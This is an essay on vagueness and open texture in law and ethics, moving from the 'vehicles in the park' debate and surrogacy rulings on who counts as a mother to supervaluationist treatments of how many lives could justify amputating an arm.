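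Ronald Dworkin, the American philosopher who succeeded Hart in his chair at Oxford, held that the law contains principles as well as rules. One of his main examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who murdered his grandfather to inherit under the old man's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Dworkin observed that the judges in such cases, including those who dissent, argue about what the law already is, rather than as if the rules had run out and left them free to legislate. He added that if Hart were right, the losing side would lose because of a law that a judge made after the event.

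Dworkin thought that even in a hard case one side is normally entitled to win, because the principles that best fit and justify the community's past legal decisions favour it. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited skill and time, who could work out which side that is. Ordinary judges do this less well and often disagree, but their inability to prove an answer to everyone's satisfaction doesn't show that there is none. On his view, a judge can be wrong about whether the rule bans roller skates even if nobody can ever prove it.

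On this view, a case can have a right legal answer even if "vehicle" has no sharp boundary. Suppose the law includes a principle that courts should punish people only for what a statute clearly forbids. Then a judge must acquit the skater even if there is no right answer to whether roller skates are vehicles.

The main doubt about this is whether principles are any more definite than rules. "Clearly forbids" is vague too, so it will sometimes be unclear whether the statute clearly forbids what someone did, such as riding a motorised skateboard. In his Oxford thesis, Endicott (1997) argues that vague language makes some but not all of the law's requirements indeterminate. He defends this against theorists who think judges can find enough in the law, beyond the lawmakers' words, to decide every case.

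Dworkin also held that lawmakers who forbid something "cruel" or "unfair" lay down the concept itself, not their own conception of what falls under it, so judges can correct the lawmakers' mistakes about cruelty. *Open Textured Terms and the Place of Discretion in Law and Ethics* (1982), a doctoral dissertation, replies that this distinction cannot eliminate all non-trivial discretion. The distinction does not help much with "vehicle", since few people think there is a deep truth about what a vehicle really is. It looks more promising for "cruel", where people do seem to be arguing about something real. But then the legal question has a right answer only if the moral question does. The same holds for Dworkin's larger theory, because deciding which principles best *justify* past decisions is partly a moral question. Dworkin was content with this, but anyone who doubts that hard moral questions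 have answers will not be.

### Whether a sharp boundary would give the judge something to discover

Epistemicism seems to give judges an answer more directly. If "vehicle" has a sharp boundary, roller skates fall on one side of it, and a judge who puts them on the other side says something false. Endicott accepts that epistemicism, if true, would refute his own claim about indeterminacy. But he rejects it and criticises the idea that the way people use a word fixes a boundary for it. People call cars vehicles, don't call shoes vehicles, and hesitate or disagree about skates. It is hard to see how this could fix an exact boundary. An epistemicist can reply that use may do so in a way too complicated for anyone to trace, but she would still need to give some reason to believe that it does.

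Suppose that it does. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, argues that much less follows for judges than people have thought. He begins with an argument by the philosopher Scott Soames, which two towns can illustrate. Both ban vehicles from the park, the first because cars and motorcycles had been polluting it, and the second because overcrowding had caused accidents on its paths. In each town, a skateboarder ends up in court. It seems sensible for the first town to allow skateboards and for the second to forbid them. Soames thinks this shows why vague laws are useful, since they let lawmakers leave difficult cases to somebody who will know more about them.

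According to Soames, an epistemicist can't endorse these different verdicts. If the statute already settles every case, a judge's first duty is to apply it as it most probably stands. Skateboards resemble known vehicles more than known non-vehicles (Silk's example of a non-vehicle is the number 7), so they are probably vehicles, and both towns must ban them. The inference from resemblance looks weak, since a park bench also resembles a car more than the number 7 does.

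Silk raises a different objection. Epistemicists say that a word's exact meaning depends on how people use it, and lawmakers' reasons for choosing a word may be part of that use. Epistemicists also accept semantic plasticity, the tendency of exact meaning to shift with tiny differences in use. So for all we know, "vehicle" covers skateboards in the crowded town's rule but not in the polluted town's. Evidence of each town's purpose would be evidence of where the boundary of "vehicle" lies in its rule. A judge who followed Fuller's advice could be trying to discover what a word means, although she could never be sure she had succeeded.

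Silk also describes a legal system in which epistemicism is true and judges still make law. In this system a judge may rule either way in a borderline case, and her ruling changes what "vehicle" means in the statute from then on. There was already a fact about whether the lawmakers' word covered skateboards, but she had no duty to follow it. If she rules that skateboards are vehicles, the sentence "Skateboards are vehicles" is true in its new sense, even if it was false in the old one, because the ruling has changed the word's meaning and not the skateboards. Silk compares this with the fact that if people used "leg" to mean "tail", horses would still not have one leg, even though the sentence "Horses have one leg" would then be true.

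He also argues for the converse. Someone who rejects epistemicism could hold that legal settings give words exact standards that casual talk does not, and that judges must keep to the standards the lawmakers' setting supplied. On that view, whether a word applies to a borderline case would have no answer in conversation but would always have one in a statute.

Silk seems right that a theory of vagueness does not tell judges what they are allowed to do. But his lawmaking epistemicist pays a price. If the lawmakers' word excluded skateboards, the first skateboarder to lose did something that the rule, as it then stood, permitted. Hart's skater can complain that there was no law against what he did until the judge made one. This one can complain that the law was on his side. So a judge may be within her rights in giving a ruling and still be wrong about what the lawmakers' word meant, and epistemicism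 bears only on the question about the word. (People who have to obey the rule will hardly notice the difference. As Silk says, a ruling may look equally arbitrary to them whether the law had no answer or had one that nobody could know.)

### How people apply such rules

Hart and Fuller relied on their own sense of what a rule covers. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) put similar questions to volunteers recruited mostly through social media, many of whom were lawyers or law students.

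In the first of four studies, 272 people read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after a customer's dog had run around, jumped and barked. They read that he wanted to spare his customers such nuisances, and each person then judged four of eight cases. Of those who judged a misbehaving dog, 96% said that the customer who brought it had broken the rule. The figure was 90% for a quiet dog that people could easily mistake for a toy, 48% for a guide dog, 44% for a stuffed dog and 7% for a goldfish.

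The second study separated a rule's wording from its purpose. The researchers gave 200 people four rules (about shoes in a house, phones in class, sleeping at a station and vehicles in a park) and varied whether somebody violated the wording, the purpose, both or neither.

| What the person went against | Estimated chance of a "yes, broke the rule" |
|---|---|
| Wording and purpose | 93% |
| Wording only | 62% |
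| Purpose only | 22% |
| Neither | 4% |

The 98 people with legal training responded similarly, with 58% for violations of wording only and 25% for violations of purpose only. This favours Hart over Fuller, but less than it may seem to. Struchiner and colleagues concede that they did not check whether the violations of wording in their study were more serious than the violations of purpose. All the participants had also read the rule's purpose, which visitors to a park usually have not.

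The vehicle rule was the exception to the pattern. The researchers had intended the toy car to violate the rule's wording but not its purpose. But the 55 people who judged this case mostly denied that it violated the wording, giving it an average of 2.53 on a scale from 1 ("clearly not") to 7 ("clearly yes"). The researchers think these respondents saw it as a toy and not a car. Hart had used the toy car as an example of a doubtful case, but the respondents seem to have found it less doubtful than he did.

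For the third study, the researchers wrote 24 cases that they meant to be unclear. In one, Congress forbids drivers to send text messages after a young woman holding her phone causes a deadly accident. Felipe then dictates a message to his phone while driving, and crashes. Some of the 175 participants judged whether each person had broken the rule, others whether the person had done what its wording describes, and others whether the person deserved moral blame. Judgments about whether the rule was broken correlated to a similar degree with judgments about wording (0.55) and blame (0.61). People also disagreed a great deal. The average rating for whether Felipe had broken the law was 3.11 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 2.15.

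The last study, with 364 people, returned to cases that clearly violated either the rule's wording or its purpose. People's verdicts depended on whether the researchers also asked about blame. Without that question, people were about equally ready to say that the rule had been broken in both sorts of case (3.46 for wording and 3.54 for purpose, again out of 7). When the researchers also asked whether the person was to blame, the average for wording rose to 4.58, while the average for purpose barely changed, at 3.45.

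Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations, and the results fit both. People's concept of a rule may include both its wording and its purpose. Or it may include only the wording, but people may be reluctant to say "he broke the rule" about somebody who did nothing wrong unless they can also say separately that he is not to blame. If the second explanation is right, some of those who said that the guide dog's owner had not broken the rule thought that he had, and were excusing him.

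This limits what we can learn from a poll. In all the theories in this debate, a word's meaning depends at least partly on how people use it, so if nearly everyone says that a misbehaving dog breaks a rule against dogs, that is good evidence that it does. An even split over the guide dog is much less informative, because Hart, Dworkin and an epistemicist would all have expected disagreement. Hart could say that the guide dog is in the penumbra, an epistemicist that about half of the respondents were wrong, and Dworkin that the respondents should have considered what a decent community owes to blind people.

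Agreement about an unforeseen case also would not show that the case had an answer before anyone judged it. The islanders in Jackman's story all agree about aeroplanes, but they would have agreed on the opposite if the first one had been on the ground. People also have a practical reason to converge on a rule's wording, because those who disagree about what is good can still predict what others will take the words to require. As Hart saw, courts and the public gradually settle familiar cases in this way, moving them from the penumbra into the core. A survey taken afterwards could show that roller skates are now vehicles under the rule, but not whether the first judge to rule on them had discovered this or decided it.

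## Who is the mother when egg and womb belong to different women

Unlike "vehicle", "mother" seemed at first to have hardly any doubtful cases. In a dictionary entry on open texture quoted by Shapiro and Roberts, Simon Blackburn says that the word is not vague, but that technology reveals its open texture by letting one woman produce the egg, another carry the foetus and a third rear the baby. He thinks it is then "fruitless" to ask which is the real mother, because people developed the word for circumstances in which the question did not arise.

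Stepmothers and adoptive mothers have always reared children they did not give birth to, and people had words for them. But until doctors learned to fertilise one woman's egg in a laboratory and place the embryo in another woman, everyone could assume that the woman who gave birth to a child had also supplied the egg.

Shapiro and Roberts describe this as the failure of a presupposition, roughly something speakers take for granted when they use a word. As long as the presupposition holds, the different criteria for the word pick out the same things. If one person thinks a mother is whoever gives birth and another thinks she is the female genetic parent, they will agree about every actual mother and may never discover that their ideas differ. Once the presupposition fails, the criteria pick out different people, and we can't tell from past agreement which one anyone was following. Waismann's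 cat also fits this pattern, since we take for granted that cats do not revive from death. Shapiro and Roberts don't claim that all open texture works this way, and Hart's roller skates seem to be an exception, because nobody had ever assumed that everything with wheels has an engine.

In the Bible, two women come before King Solomon, each claiming to have given birth to the same baby. One of them is lying, and Solomon orders the baby cut in two to find out which. In modern surrogacy and egg donation cases, the women can agree on every fact about the egg, the pregnancy and the birth and still need a judge to decide who the mother is.

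### Two proofs of motherhood in California

Crispina Calvert had a hysterectomy in 1984 but could still produce eggs. In January 1990, she and her husband Mark signed a contract with Anna Johnson, who agreed to carry an embryo made from their egg and sperm and to give up all parental rights to the child. The Calverts agreed to pay her $10,000 in instalments. The two sides fell out during the pregnancy, and Johnson wrote that she would not give up the child unless they paid the balance. Each side went to court, and the boy was born in September before any court had ruled on who his mother was.

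In *Johnson v. Calvert*, the California Supreme Court had to apply the Uniform Parentage Act, a 1975 statute meant to end the legal distinction between legitimate and illegitimate children. Its drafters were not thinking about surrogacy. Panelli (1993) wrote for the majority that this was no reason to set the statute aside, since courts often have to apply a law to facts the legislature never contemplated. He mentions a man convicted of burglary for entering a home to sell fraudulent securities. The wording of the burglary law covered him, although legislators had probably not imagined such a case.

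The statute in Johnson's case was hard to apply because its words covered both women. It allowed a woman to establish that she was the natural mother by proving that she had given birth or by other means, which the court took to include the blood tests used for fathers. Johnson had the first kind of proof and Calvert had the second. Panelli found no clear preference for either in the statute. An old Latin maxim holds that gestation "demonstrates" who the mother is, but Panelli quotes a legal scholar who noticed that this is ambiguous. Giving birth may be what makes a woman a mother, or it may only be conclusive evidence of the genetic relationship that makes her one. Lawyers had no reason to ask which when the woman who gave birth was always the genetic mother.

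The majority therefore used a further criterion, the women's intentions. It held that when one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth, the natural mother is the one who set out to have a child to raise as her own. The Calverts had started the process, and they would never have let Johnson carry the embryo if she had said at the outset that she meant to be its mother. The majority accepted that in egg donation this test makes the woman who gives birth the natural mother, because she is the one who intends to raise the child. In both kinds of case one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth, so the biological facts alone do not decide who the mother is.

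The American Civil Liberties Union suggested that the boy had two mothers. The majority rejected this because recognising Johnson would "diminish Crispina's role as mother". That is a reason not to treat Johnson as a mother, but it does not show that she wasn't one.

The court voted 6–1, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported, with Joyce Kennard, the only woman on the court, dissenting. Another judge, Armand Arabian, agreed that Calvert was the mother but thought the majority should have let the legislature decide whether surrogacy contracts are acceptable. Kennard agreed that both women had a claim under the statute and that the statute did not say how to choose between them. But she found the majority's arguments for deciding by intention poor. The child's existence depended on Johnson as well as on the Calverts. The majority had also quoted an author who credits the couple with the *idea*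 of the child. Kennard replied that having an idea can make you the owner of a song, but nobody owns a child. She added that courts do not order people to hand over children under a contract as if they were "a truckload of nuts and bolts".

She would have asked which woman could best take on the responsibilities of motherhood, given the interests of the child, and she expressed no view on who that was. The majority answered that she had confused parentage with custody, and that a court must establish who the parents are before it decides who should look after the child. That order sounds right for ordinary families, but the majority did not quite keep to it, because one of their arguments for intention was that adults who plan a child are likely to be good for it.

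### An Ohio judge prefers genetics

The next year, a trial judge in Ohio had to rule on nearly the same arrangement, but this time the two women agreed. Shelly Belsito had also had a hysterectomy, and her younger sister Carol Clark offered to carry a child for her and her husband. Clark wanted no payment and planned to be only the child's aunt. But the hospital told Belsito that under Ohio law it would have to list Clark as the mother, and the baby as the illegitimate "Baby Boy Clark". The couple went to court shortly before the birth to prevent this.

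In *Belsito v. Clark*, Spicer states the presupposition that failed: "Birth and blood/genetics were one." Ohio had adopted its own version of the Uniform Parentage Act, so both sisters could again qualify as the mother. Spicer rejected the California test partly because intentions can be hard to prove and two women may both intend to raise the child. He also objected that the test lets people give up or even sell parental rights by private agreement. Adoption law forbids this, and requires that a mother be able to decide without pressure and that the state approve the new parents. Finally, he objected that the test gives too little weight to the people whose genes the child has, since nobody should reproduce another person's genes without that person's consent.

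So Spicer made genetics the primary test. The people who provided the child's genes are its natural parents and, unless they waive their rights, its legal parents too. A woman who gives birth to a child from someone else's egg can become its legal mother only if they waive those rights. He argued that this was the more traditional rule, because the law had always identified parents chiefly by blood. His evidence is lopsided, because much of it concerns comparing a child's features or blood with those of an alleged parent. Courts have mostly had to do this for fathers, whose parenthood cannot be proved by pregnancy. Spicer himself says that in disputes about mothers, the law had favoured the woman who gave birth.

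Spicer's rule was awkward for women who use donated eggs, because it made the donor the child's natural mother. In one custody dispute, an Ohio husband cited the ruling to support his claim to children born from donated eggs (Religion News Service, 1996). An appeal court nevertheless upheld Spicer's test in a surrogacy case in 2005 (recounted in Ohio Court of Appeals, 2006). The legislature then adopted a different rule for donated embryos. *Parentage of children resulting from embryo donation* (Ohio Revised Code, 2006) makes the woman who gives birth the "natural mother". In Ohio law, the phrase therefore meant the genetic mother after surrogacy and the birth mother after embryo donation.

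### The British rule

In Britain, the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984), chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, addressed the question before the courts had to. It knew of only one live birth from a donated egg, in Australia, but expected that someone would eventually have to decide who the mother was. It recommended that the woman giving birth should be the mother for all purposes, and that an egg donor, like a sperm donor, should have no rights or duties. It gave its reason as a wish "to achieve some certainty", and did not claim to have found out what motherhood really consists in.

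Parliament made this the law in 1990 and re-enacted it in section 33 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*. If doctors place an embryo, or sperm and eggs, in a woman, she "and no other woman" is to be treated as the mother of the child. According to the Act's explanatory notes, motherhood can then pass through adoption or a parental order, which is how a couple become the legal parents after surrogacy. Johnson and Clark would both have been mothers in British law until such a transfer.

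The three rules compare as follows.

| | California (*Johnson*) | Ohio (*Belsito*) | UK (2008 Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surrogate carries a couple's embryo, and they mean to raise the child | The woman who supplied the egg | The woman who supplied the egg | The woman who gives birth |
| A woman carries a child from a donated egg and means to raise it | The woman who gives birth | The woman who supplied the egg, though she can waive her rights | The woman who gives birth |

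### New cases for the repaired concept

The rule that a mother is the woman who gives birth still left some cases unsettled. A transgender man in England, legally recognised as male, became pregnant and gave birth, and asked to be named on the birth certificate as the child's father. McFarlane (2019), in *The Queen (on the application of TT) v Registrar General*, remarked that no court had ever had to define "mother" at English common law. He ruled that the claimant was the mother because, according to a summary from the Judiciary of England and Wales (2022), being a mother, "whilst hitherto always associated with being female", is the status of whoever carries and gives birth to a child. The claimant lost again in the Court of Appeal, in *Regina (McConnell) v Registrar General for England and Wales* (2020). Section 33 refers to "the woman" who carries the child, so its drafters probably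 assumed that only women give birth.

Mitochondrial donation raises a different difficulty, because the child inherits DNA from two women. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply it with energy, contain a little DNA of their own. Children inherit this DNA from the egg, and faults in it can cause severe disease. To avoid this, doctors can fertilise the intended mother's egg and move its nuclear DNA, which includes nearly all the genes, into a donor's fertilised egg from which they have removed the nuclear DNA. In July 2025, a team in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born in the UK after this treatment. About 0.1% of their DNA comes from the donor, and the rest comes from their two parents.

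The British rule is easy to apply to these babies. The woman who gave birth is the mother, and the words "no other woman" exclude the donor. Spicer's rule is harder to apply. He held that those who provide a child's genes are its natural parents, and the dictionary he quoted on blood relations counts any share of common blood, "however small". Taken literally, this makes the donor a parent. Spicer would surely have wanted to exclude her, and he could have done so by requiring a larger share of the genes, but then he would have had to say how much larger. Doctors cannot at present choose what share of a woman's genes a child inherits, but if they could, we could construct a sorites for "genetic mother". So a rule that repairs a concept with open texture can leave it vague.

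The British rule in section 33 would not identify a mother if doctors grew an embryo to term in an artificial womb, because nobody would have carried the child.

### Whether two of the three got it wrong

Panelli and Spicer could both have been right, because each ruled on who counts as a natural mother in his own state. Parliament made no claim, since it gave an instruction to treat a woman as the mother, and an instruction cannot be true or false. The two American courts would also have agreed about both babies, since in each case the woman who supplied the egg meant to raise the child. They disagreed only about why she was the mother, and so about how to decide other cases.

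Still, the two states had versions of the same model statute, so we can ask what "natural mother" already meant in it. If Blackburn is right, there was no answer, and each court settled an open question. The judges largely saw it this way. Spicer said he was using existing law to "fashion new law", and Kennard wrote that her court was "of necessity making a rule". This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a judge may feel that he is making a decision when he is overlooking an existing answer, just as Jackman's islander could feel that he had made a discovery when there was nothing to discover.

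An epistemicist will say there was an answer, but it is hard to see what could have determined it. Every mother anyone had met had both supplied the egg and given birth, so past use of the word fits either criterion equally well. There is also no obvious reference magnet, because genetic descent and pregnancy are both real biological relations, much as the race and the species were both real groups in the case of Grant's zebra.

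A supervaluationist can treat the two criteria as two precisifications of "mother". Each makes a different woman the boy's only mother, so it is neither true nor false that Calvert was his mother. If we also allow a reading on which either criterion is enough, he has two mothers on that reading, so even the number of his mothers is unsettled. But the court would still have said something false on every reading if it had named, for example, Mark Calvert's sister. And a ruling that is not false may still be badly supported, which was Kennard's complaint about the majority.

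### From "mother" to "harm", "consent" and "permissible"

Waismann attributed open texture to most of our *empirical* concepts, such as "cat" and "gold", which we use to describe things. "Mother" is empirical too, but we also use it to decide who has to look after a child and who may take him home. The California statute defines the parent-child relationship partly by the rights and duties that go with it. After the trial court ruled that Johnson had no parental rights, it ended her visits to the boy. If a word with such consequences can have open texture, perhaps words we use mainly to evaluate can have it too.

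The surrogacy cases suggest that "consent" is a good candidate for open texture. Usually, somebody who consents to something agrees to it beforehand and is still willing when it happens. Johnson agreed in January to give up the child but was no longer willing by July. Panelli saw no reason why her change of heart should make a difference. The Warnock committee, however, expected British courts to order a surrogate to hand over a child only in very exceptional circumstances. The word has open texture if, as may be the case, neither past use of "consent" nor any further fact about Johnson settles whether she had consented to losing the boy.

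The same can happen with "harm". Someone who has been harmed is normally both in a bad state and worse off than she would otherwise have been. But suppose doctors knowingly choose an embryo with a serious disease over a healthy one. The resulting child is in a bad state but not worse off than she would otherwise have been, because she would not have existed. *Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) gives a similar account of moral responsibility. Perhaps a fully responsible agent is rational, governs herself and can act on moral considerations, while an agent with only two of these features is a borderline case. Dougherty counts this as vagueness, but it has the same structure as the case of "mother", since criteria that are normally met together can be met separately.

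"Permissible" may be the most important example. When people trade freely and nobody suffers, we usually say that their trade is permissible. Paid surrogacy may meet both conditions, but critics, some of whom Kennard quotes, object that it treats women and children as goods for sale. If neither our past use of "permissible" nor the facts determine how these considerations rank, then on this argument we have to decide, rather than discover, whether paid surrogacy is permissible.

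The best reply to this argument is that a moral question remains after we have settled how to use the word. Once a chemist has told us everything about the atoms of a strange metal, we only have to decide whether to call it gold. In the surrogacy case, we can stop using the word "mother" on its own and call Calvert the genetic mother and Johnson the gestational mother, and nobody will disagree. But we still have to decide who will raise the boy, and we can still ask whether Johnson was treated unjustly. Parliament can decide who counts as the mother in law, but it cannot make it fair to take a baby from the woman who has just given birth to him, or unfair to refuse him to the couple who planned him.

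The British debate bears this out. The law has been clear since 1990, but people still disagree about whether section 33 is a good rule. Progress Educational Trust's *'Irresponsible, bizarre and unnatural.'* describes a survey of surrogates who did not want the law to regard them as the mothers of the children they bore. The Law Commissions, which advise on reform, have since preferred a scheme that would register the intended parents as the legal parents from birth, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Pandora's box*.

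This question may have a right answer. On the view Dougherty calls robust realism, moral properties are part of the basic structure of the world and do not depend on how we think or talk about it. If so, all three authorities may have been right about the law and still have wronged one of the women.

Someone who thinks that moral concepts have open texture can reply that perhaps nothing settles who ought to have had the boy either. We have to ask that question in words such as "fair" and "ought", which we also learned from familiar cases. In those cases, what a woman has promised, what she has gone through in pregnancy and what is good for the child do not usually conflict as they did in Johnson's case.

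This may be true, but "ought" differs from "mother". A British lawyer can say that Johnson would have been the mother in British law, a Californian can say that Calvert is the mother in Californian law, and each can accept what the other says. But if one says that Johnson ought to have kept the boy and the other says that she ought not, they disagree, even if people in their two countries have learned to weigh promises and pregnancies differently. Giving them separate words for what Johnson ought to do as the woman who gave birth and what she ought to do as someone who signed a contract would not help, because they would still want to know which of the two she should act on. This does not prove that the question has an answer, since people can disagree where there is nothing to be right about. But if it has no answer, we cannot supply one by redefining "ought", in the way that Parliament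 settled who the mother is by redefining "mother".

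## How many lives justify amputating an arm

Johnson's case was hard because considerations that usually agree conflicted. A moral question can also be hard because a single consideration grows by small steps. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, gives the example of amputating one person's arm to save other people's lives. The amputation is wrong if it saves one life and permissible if it saves a billion. This creates a sorites paradox about the word "permissible", because the amputation must become permissible somewhere as we add lives one at a time, but it is hard to believe that one more life could ever make the difference.

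A utilitarian who thinks that we must always produce as much pleasure as possible may reject the example, saying that saving even one life justifies amputating an arm. If amounts of pleasure are exact, she will have no borderline cases. Schoenfield accepts that such a theory leaves no room for moral vagueness, and neither does one that only ranks acts as better or worse and never calls any of them permissible. But many of us think that we may not use somebody's body like this for a modest gain, though we may when enough is at stake. Anthony Ellis and Larry Alexander have objected that people who think this need a threshold at which enough is at stake, and that any threshold would be unacceptably arbitrary. Theories of vagueness differ on whether there has to be a sharp threshold.

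### Truth on every admissible precisification

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine 1975) gave supervaluationism its best-known form. Fine treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with an invented word, "nice", for numbers. Every number above 15 is nice, every number below 13 is not, and nobody has said anything about 13, 14 and 15. We could complete the meaning of "nice" without taking back anything we have said.

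If we give "14 is nice" a third truth value, "indefinite", we can't always work out the value of a longer statement from the values of its parts, the way logicians usually do. Fine shows this with a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink", "The blob is red" and "The blob is small" are all indefinite. "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite too, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. Both longer statements join two indefinite statements with "and", yet they have different values. Fine argues that adding more truth values, or degrees of truth, does not help.

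Fine explains the difference by how we could make the words more precise. We could sharpen "pink" and "small" so that the blob is clearly both, but we could not do this with "pink" and "red", because nothing can be both at once. Fine calls such links between words penumbral connections. A way of making the words precise, or precisification, is admissible only if it respects these connections as well as the clear cases. A sentence is true if and only if it is true on every admissible precisification.

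Suppose, purely for illustration, that the admissible cut-offs for calling an amputation "permissible" are the whole numbers from 50 to 5,000. This gives 4,951 precisifications. On the first, an amputation is permissible if it saves at least 50 people; on the second, if it saves at least 51; and so on up to 5,000.

| Statement | True on how many precisifications | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amputating to save 10 people is permissible | None | False |
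| Amputating to save 1,000 people is permissible | 951 | Neither true nor false |
| Amputating to save 1,000,000 people is permissible | All 4,951 | True |
| 1,000 is the cut-off | 1 | Neither true nor false |
| Some number is the cut-off | All 4,951 | True |

It is false that we may amputate an arm to save 10 people, and false that we may not do so to save a million. At 1,000, neither verdict is false, because "permissible" comes out true on some precisifications and not on others. It comes out true on about a fifth of them, but that proportion does not make it a fifth true, or probably false.

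The last two rows are consistent, although they seem to conflict. A number is the cut-off if amputating is permissible to save that many people but not to save one fewer. Every precisification has exactly one such number, so "Some number is the cut-off" is true on all of them, but the number is different on each. "1,000 is the cut-off" is true on one precisification and false on the other 4,950, and the same goes for every number from 50 to 5,000. Any number outside that range is the cut-off on none of them. So it is true that there is a cut-off, but it is not true of any particular number that it is the cut-off, and even someone who knew everything could not name one.

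This gives the supervaluationist an answer to the sorites. The premise that one more life never makes a difference is false on every precisification, so it is false. We find it hard to give up because we look for a counterexample, and no pair of neighbouring numbers is a counterexample on every precisification.

It also follows that someone can be wrong about two borderline cases together without being wrong about either one. Suppose a hospital claims that amputating an arm is permissible to save 1,000 people but not to save 2,000, all else being equal. Neither half of the claim is false. But every precisification that allows the first amputation also allows the second, so the claim as a whole is false on all of them.

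### Precisifications that differ over a whole kind of case

Fine's theory also covers words that have no actual borderline cases but could have them. He counts such words as vague in a second sense, and says his distinction between the two senses is roughly Waismann's distinction between vagueness and open texture.

In cases of open texture, the precisifications may differ over something other than a cut-off. "Remove a head" and "make headless" are both precisifications of "decapitate", and they disagree only about people like the two-headed man. If you cut off just one of his heads, they disagree about whether you have decapitated him, so it is neither true nor false that you have.

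"Permissible" could behave the same way. Suppose doctors learn to make an amputated arm grow back within a year. Until then, taking an arm from someone who refuses has always been both an assault on his body and a permanent loss to him, so our past verdicts fit either explanation of why it is so hard to justify. On one group of precisifications, it is hard to justify because the loss is permanent, so we may take an arm that will grow back even to save one person. On the other group, it is hard to justify because it is an assault, and the cut-offs for these arms still range from 50 to 5,000 lives. Taking an ordinary arm to save 10 people is wrong on every precisification. If the arm will grow back, taking it to save 10 people is permissible on the first group and wrong on the second, so it is neither true nor false that we may take it. Taking it to save a million people is permissible on every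 precisification.

Nobody could have listed these precisifications before thinking of arms that grow back. Fine allows for this, since he does not limit the ways of making a word precise to those that some existing language can express. But we then need to know what makes a precisification admissible in a kind of case that nobody has considered. Past use clearly rules out saying that childhood ends at forty, but it settles much less about these arms. If only use can exclude a precisification, both groups are probably admissible and the question has no answer. If the moral facts already favour one of the two explanations, however, perhaps the other group was never admissible, even though speakers had done nothing to exclude it. Supervaluationism allows either description and does not settle which is right.

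### What happens to truth

Many people feel that the supervaluationist cheats when she says there is a cut-off. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sorensen imagines her adding, when pressed, that of course she does not mean there really is a sharp threshold.

Someone who believes in a threshold can defend herself with an example of Fine's. Several people claim a throne, and each is a borderline case of the rightful monarch. It is false that all of them are the rightful monarch, although it is not false of any one of them that he is. If the law also guarantees that exactly one of them is, we can truly say "One of them is the rightful monarch", even though we cannot truly say of any particular claimant that he is. The parallel is fair, though we are readier to believe that a country has exactly one monarch than that an exact number of lives justifies an amputation. It helps with Ellis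 and Alexander's objection because she does not have to defend any particular number, so nobody can accuse her of picking one arbitrarily.

A more technical objection relies on the principle that a statement "P" is true exactly when P. For example, "Snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white. Supervaluationists accept excluded middle, so they accept that amputating an arm to save 1,000 people either is permissible or is not. By the principle, "It is permissible" is true if it is permissible, and "It is not permissible" is true if it is not. So one of the two statements is true, which contradicts the supervaluationist claim that neither is.

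She can reply by rejecting the principle. On a precisification that sets the cut-off at 800, amputating to save 1,000 people is permissible. But the statement "It is permissible" is not true, because "true" means true on every precisification, and some set the cut-off above 1,000. So "If it is permissible, then 'It is permissible' is true" is false on this precisification, and therefore not true. She may still infer from an established verdict that the verdict is true. But normally, if we can infer one thing from another, we can also assert the corresponding "if" statement, and she must give that up. Although supervaluationists keep the truths of ordinary logic, Sorensen lists this among several standard forms of argument that they have to restrict, including the proof of a claim by reducing its denial to absurdity.

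Alternatively, she could keep the principle for the ordinary word "true" and use "determinately true" for what is true on every precisification. The verdict about 1,000 lives would then be either true or false, though not determinately either. Epistemicists also hold that it is true or false, but she would deny their claim that there is a hidden fact we are ignorant of. On the first reply, a surgeon who calls the amputation permissible has definitely not said anything false, whereas on the second it is indeterminate whether the surgeon has.

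### Where the admissible cut-offs begin

We wanted to avoid saying that one more life makes a difference, but our invented thresholds create two points where it does. The claim that we may amputate is false if amputating would save 49 people and no longer false if it would save 50. It becomes true when the number rises from 4,999 to 5,000.

Fine treats "admissible" as a basic notion and does not define it. A natural response is that this word is vague too. On some ways of sharpening it, the lowest admissible cut-off is 40, and on others it is 60. "There is a lowest admissible cut-off" is then true on every sharpening, although we cannot say what it is. But we can ask which ways of sharpening "admissible" are themselves admissible, and there seems to be no end to this. Some philosophers doubt that we need to start this regress. Diana Raffman points out that people do not ordinarily discuss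 borderline cases of borderline cases. Sorensen reports the reply that people also seldom talk about a million millions, although the phrase makes sense.

One might say on the supervaluationist's behalf that an unending series of this kind involves no contradiction, but she has to state her theory in vague language. She cannot give an exact list of the verdicts that are neither true nor false, and it will sometimes be unclear whether a surgeon has made a straightforward mistake. We should probably expect this, since nobody who thinks about the series has the impression that the doubtful cases begin at a particular number.

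Fine has since abandoned supervaluationism, and in a later paper proposes that vagueness concerns a whole range of cases and never a single case. If we go through the amputations one life at a time and ask for a verdict on each, we will have to withhold judgment somewhere, but not at any particular number. Sorensen compares this with the bubble in a spirit level, which must be somewhere but can move. On this view, we should only refuse to say that every case in the series is either permissible or not. We should not say that the 1,000-life case, considered on its own, is indeterminate. It is less clear how this would work for the two-headed man, whose case is puzzling without any series.

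### What an anthropologist could tell us

So far, "permissible" has seemed vague in much the same way as "child" or "red". Schoenfield argues that it cannot be if robust realism is true and morality does not depend on what we think or say.

She compares it with the colour of an apple called Kidd's Orange Red. People lie awake wondering whether an act is permissible, but even an apple enthusiast will not lie awake wondering whether the apple is really red. Once the enthusiast has looked at it closely, the only thing left to learn is how people use the word "red".

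Schoenfield then imagines Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes. Suppose speakers in his community all agree that 50 seconds is too long. In a second community, which Schoenfield calls Liberal, people use "permissible" slightly more freely and agree that 50 seconds is fine. Does a father there, in a situation just like Darryl's, speak truly when he says that looking away for 50 seconds is permissible?

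Most of us would say that if people in Liberal applied "red" or "bald" a little more freely, they would mean something slightly different by the word, and what they said would be true in their sense. Schoenfield calls the corresponding view of "permissible" shifty. A realist could accept that view without believing that a community's habits make an act permissible, since only the meaning of the word would differ.

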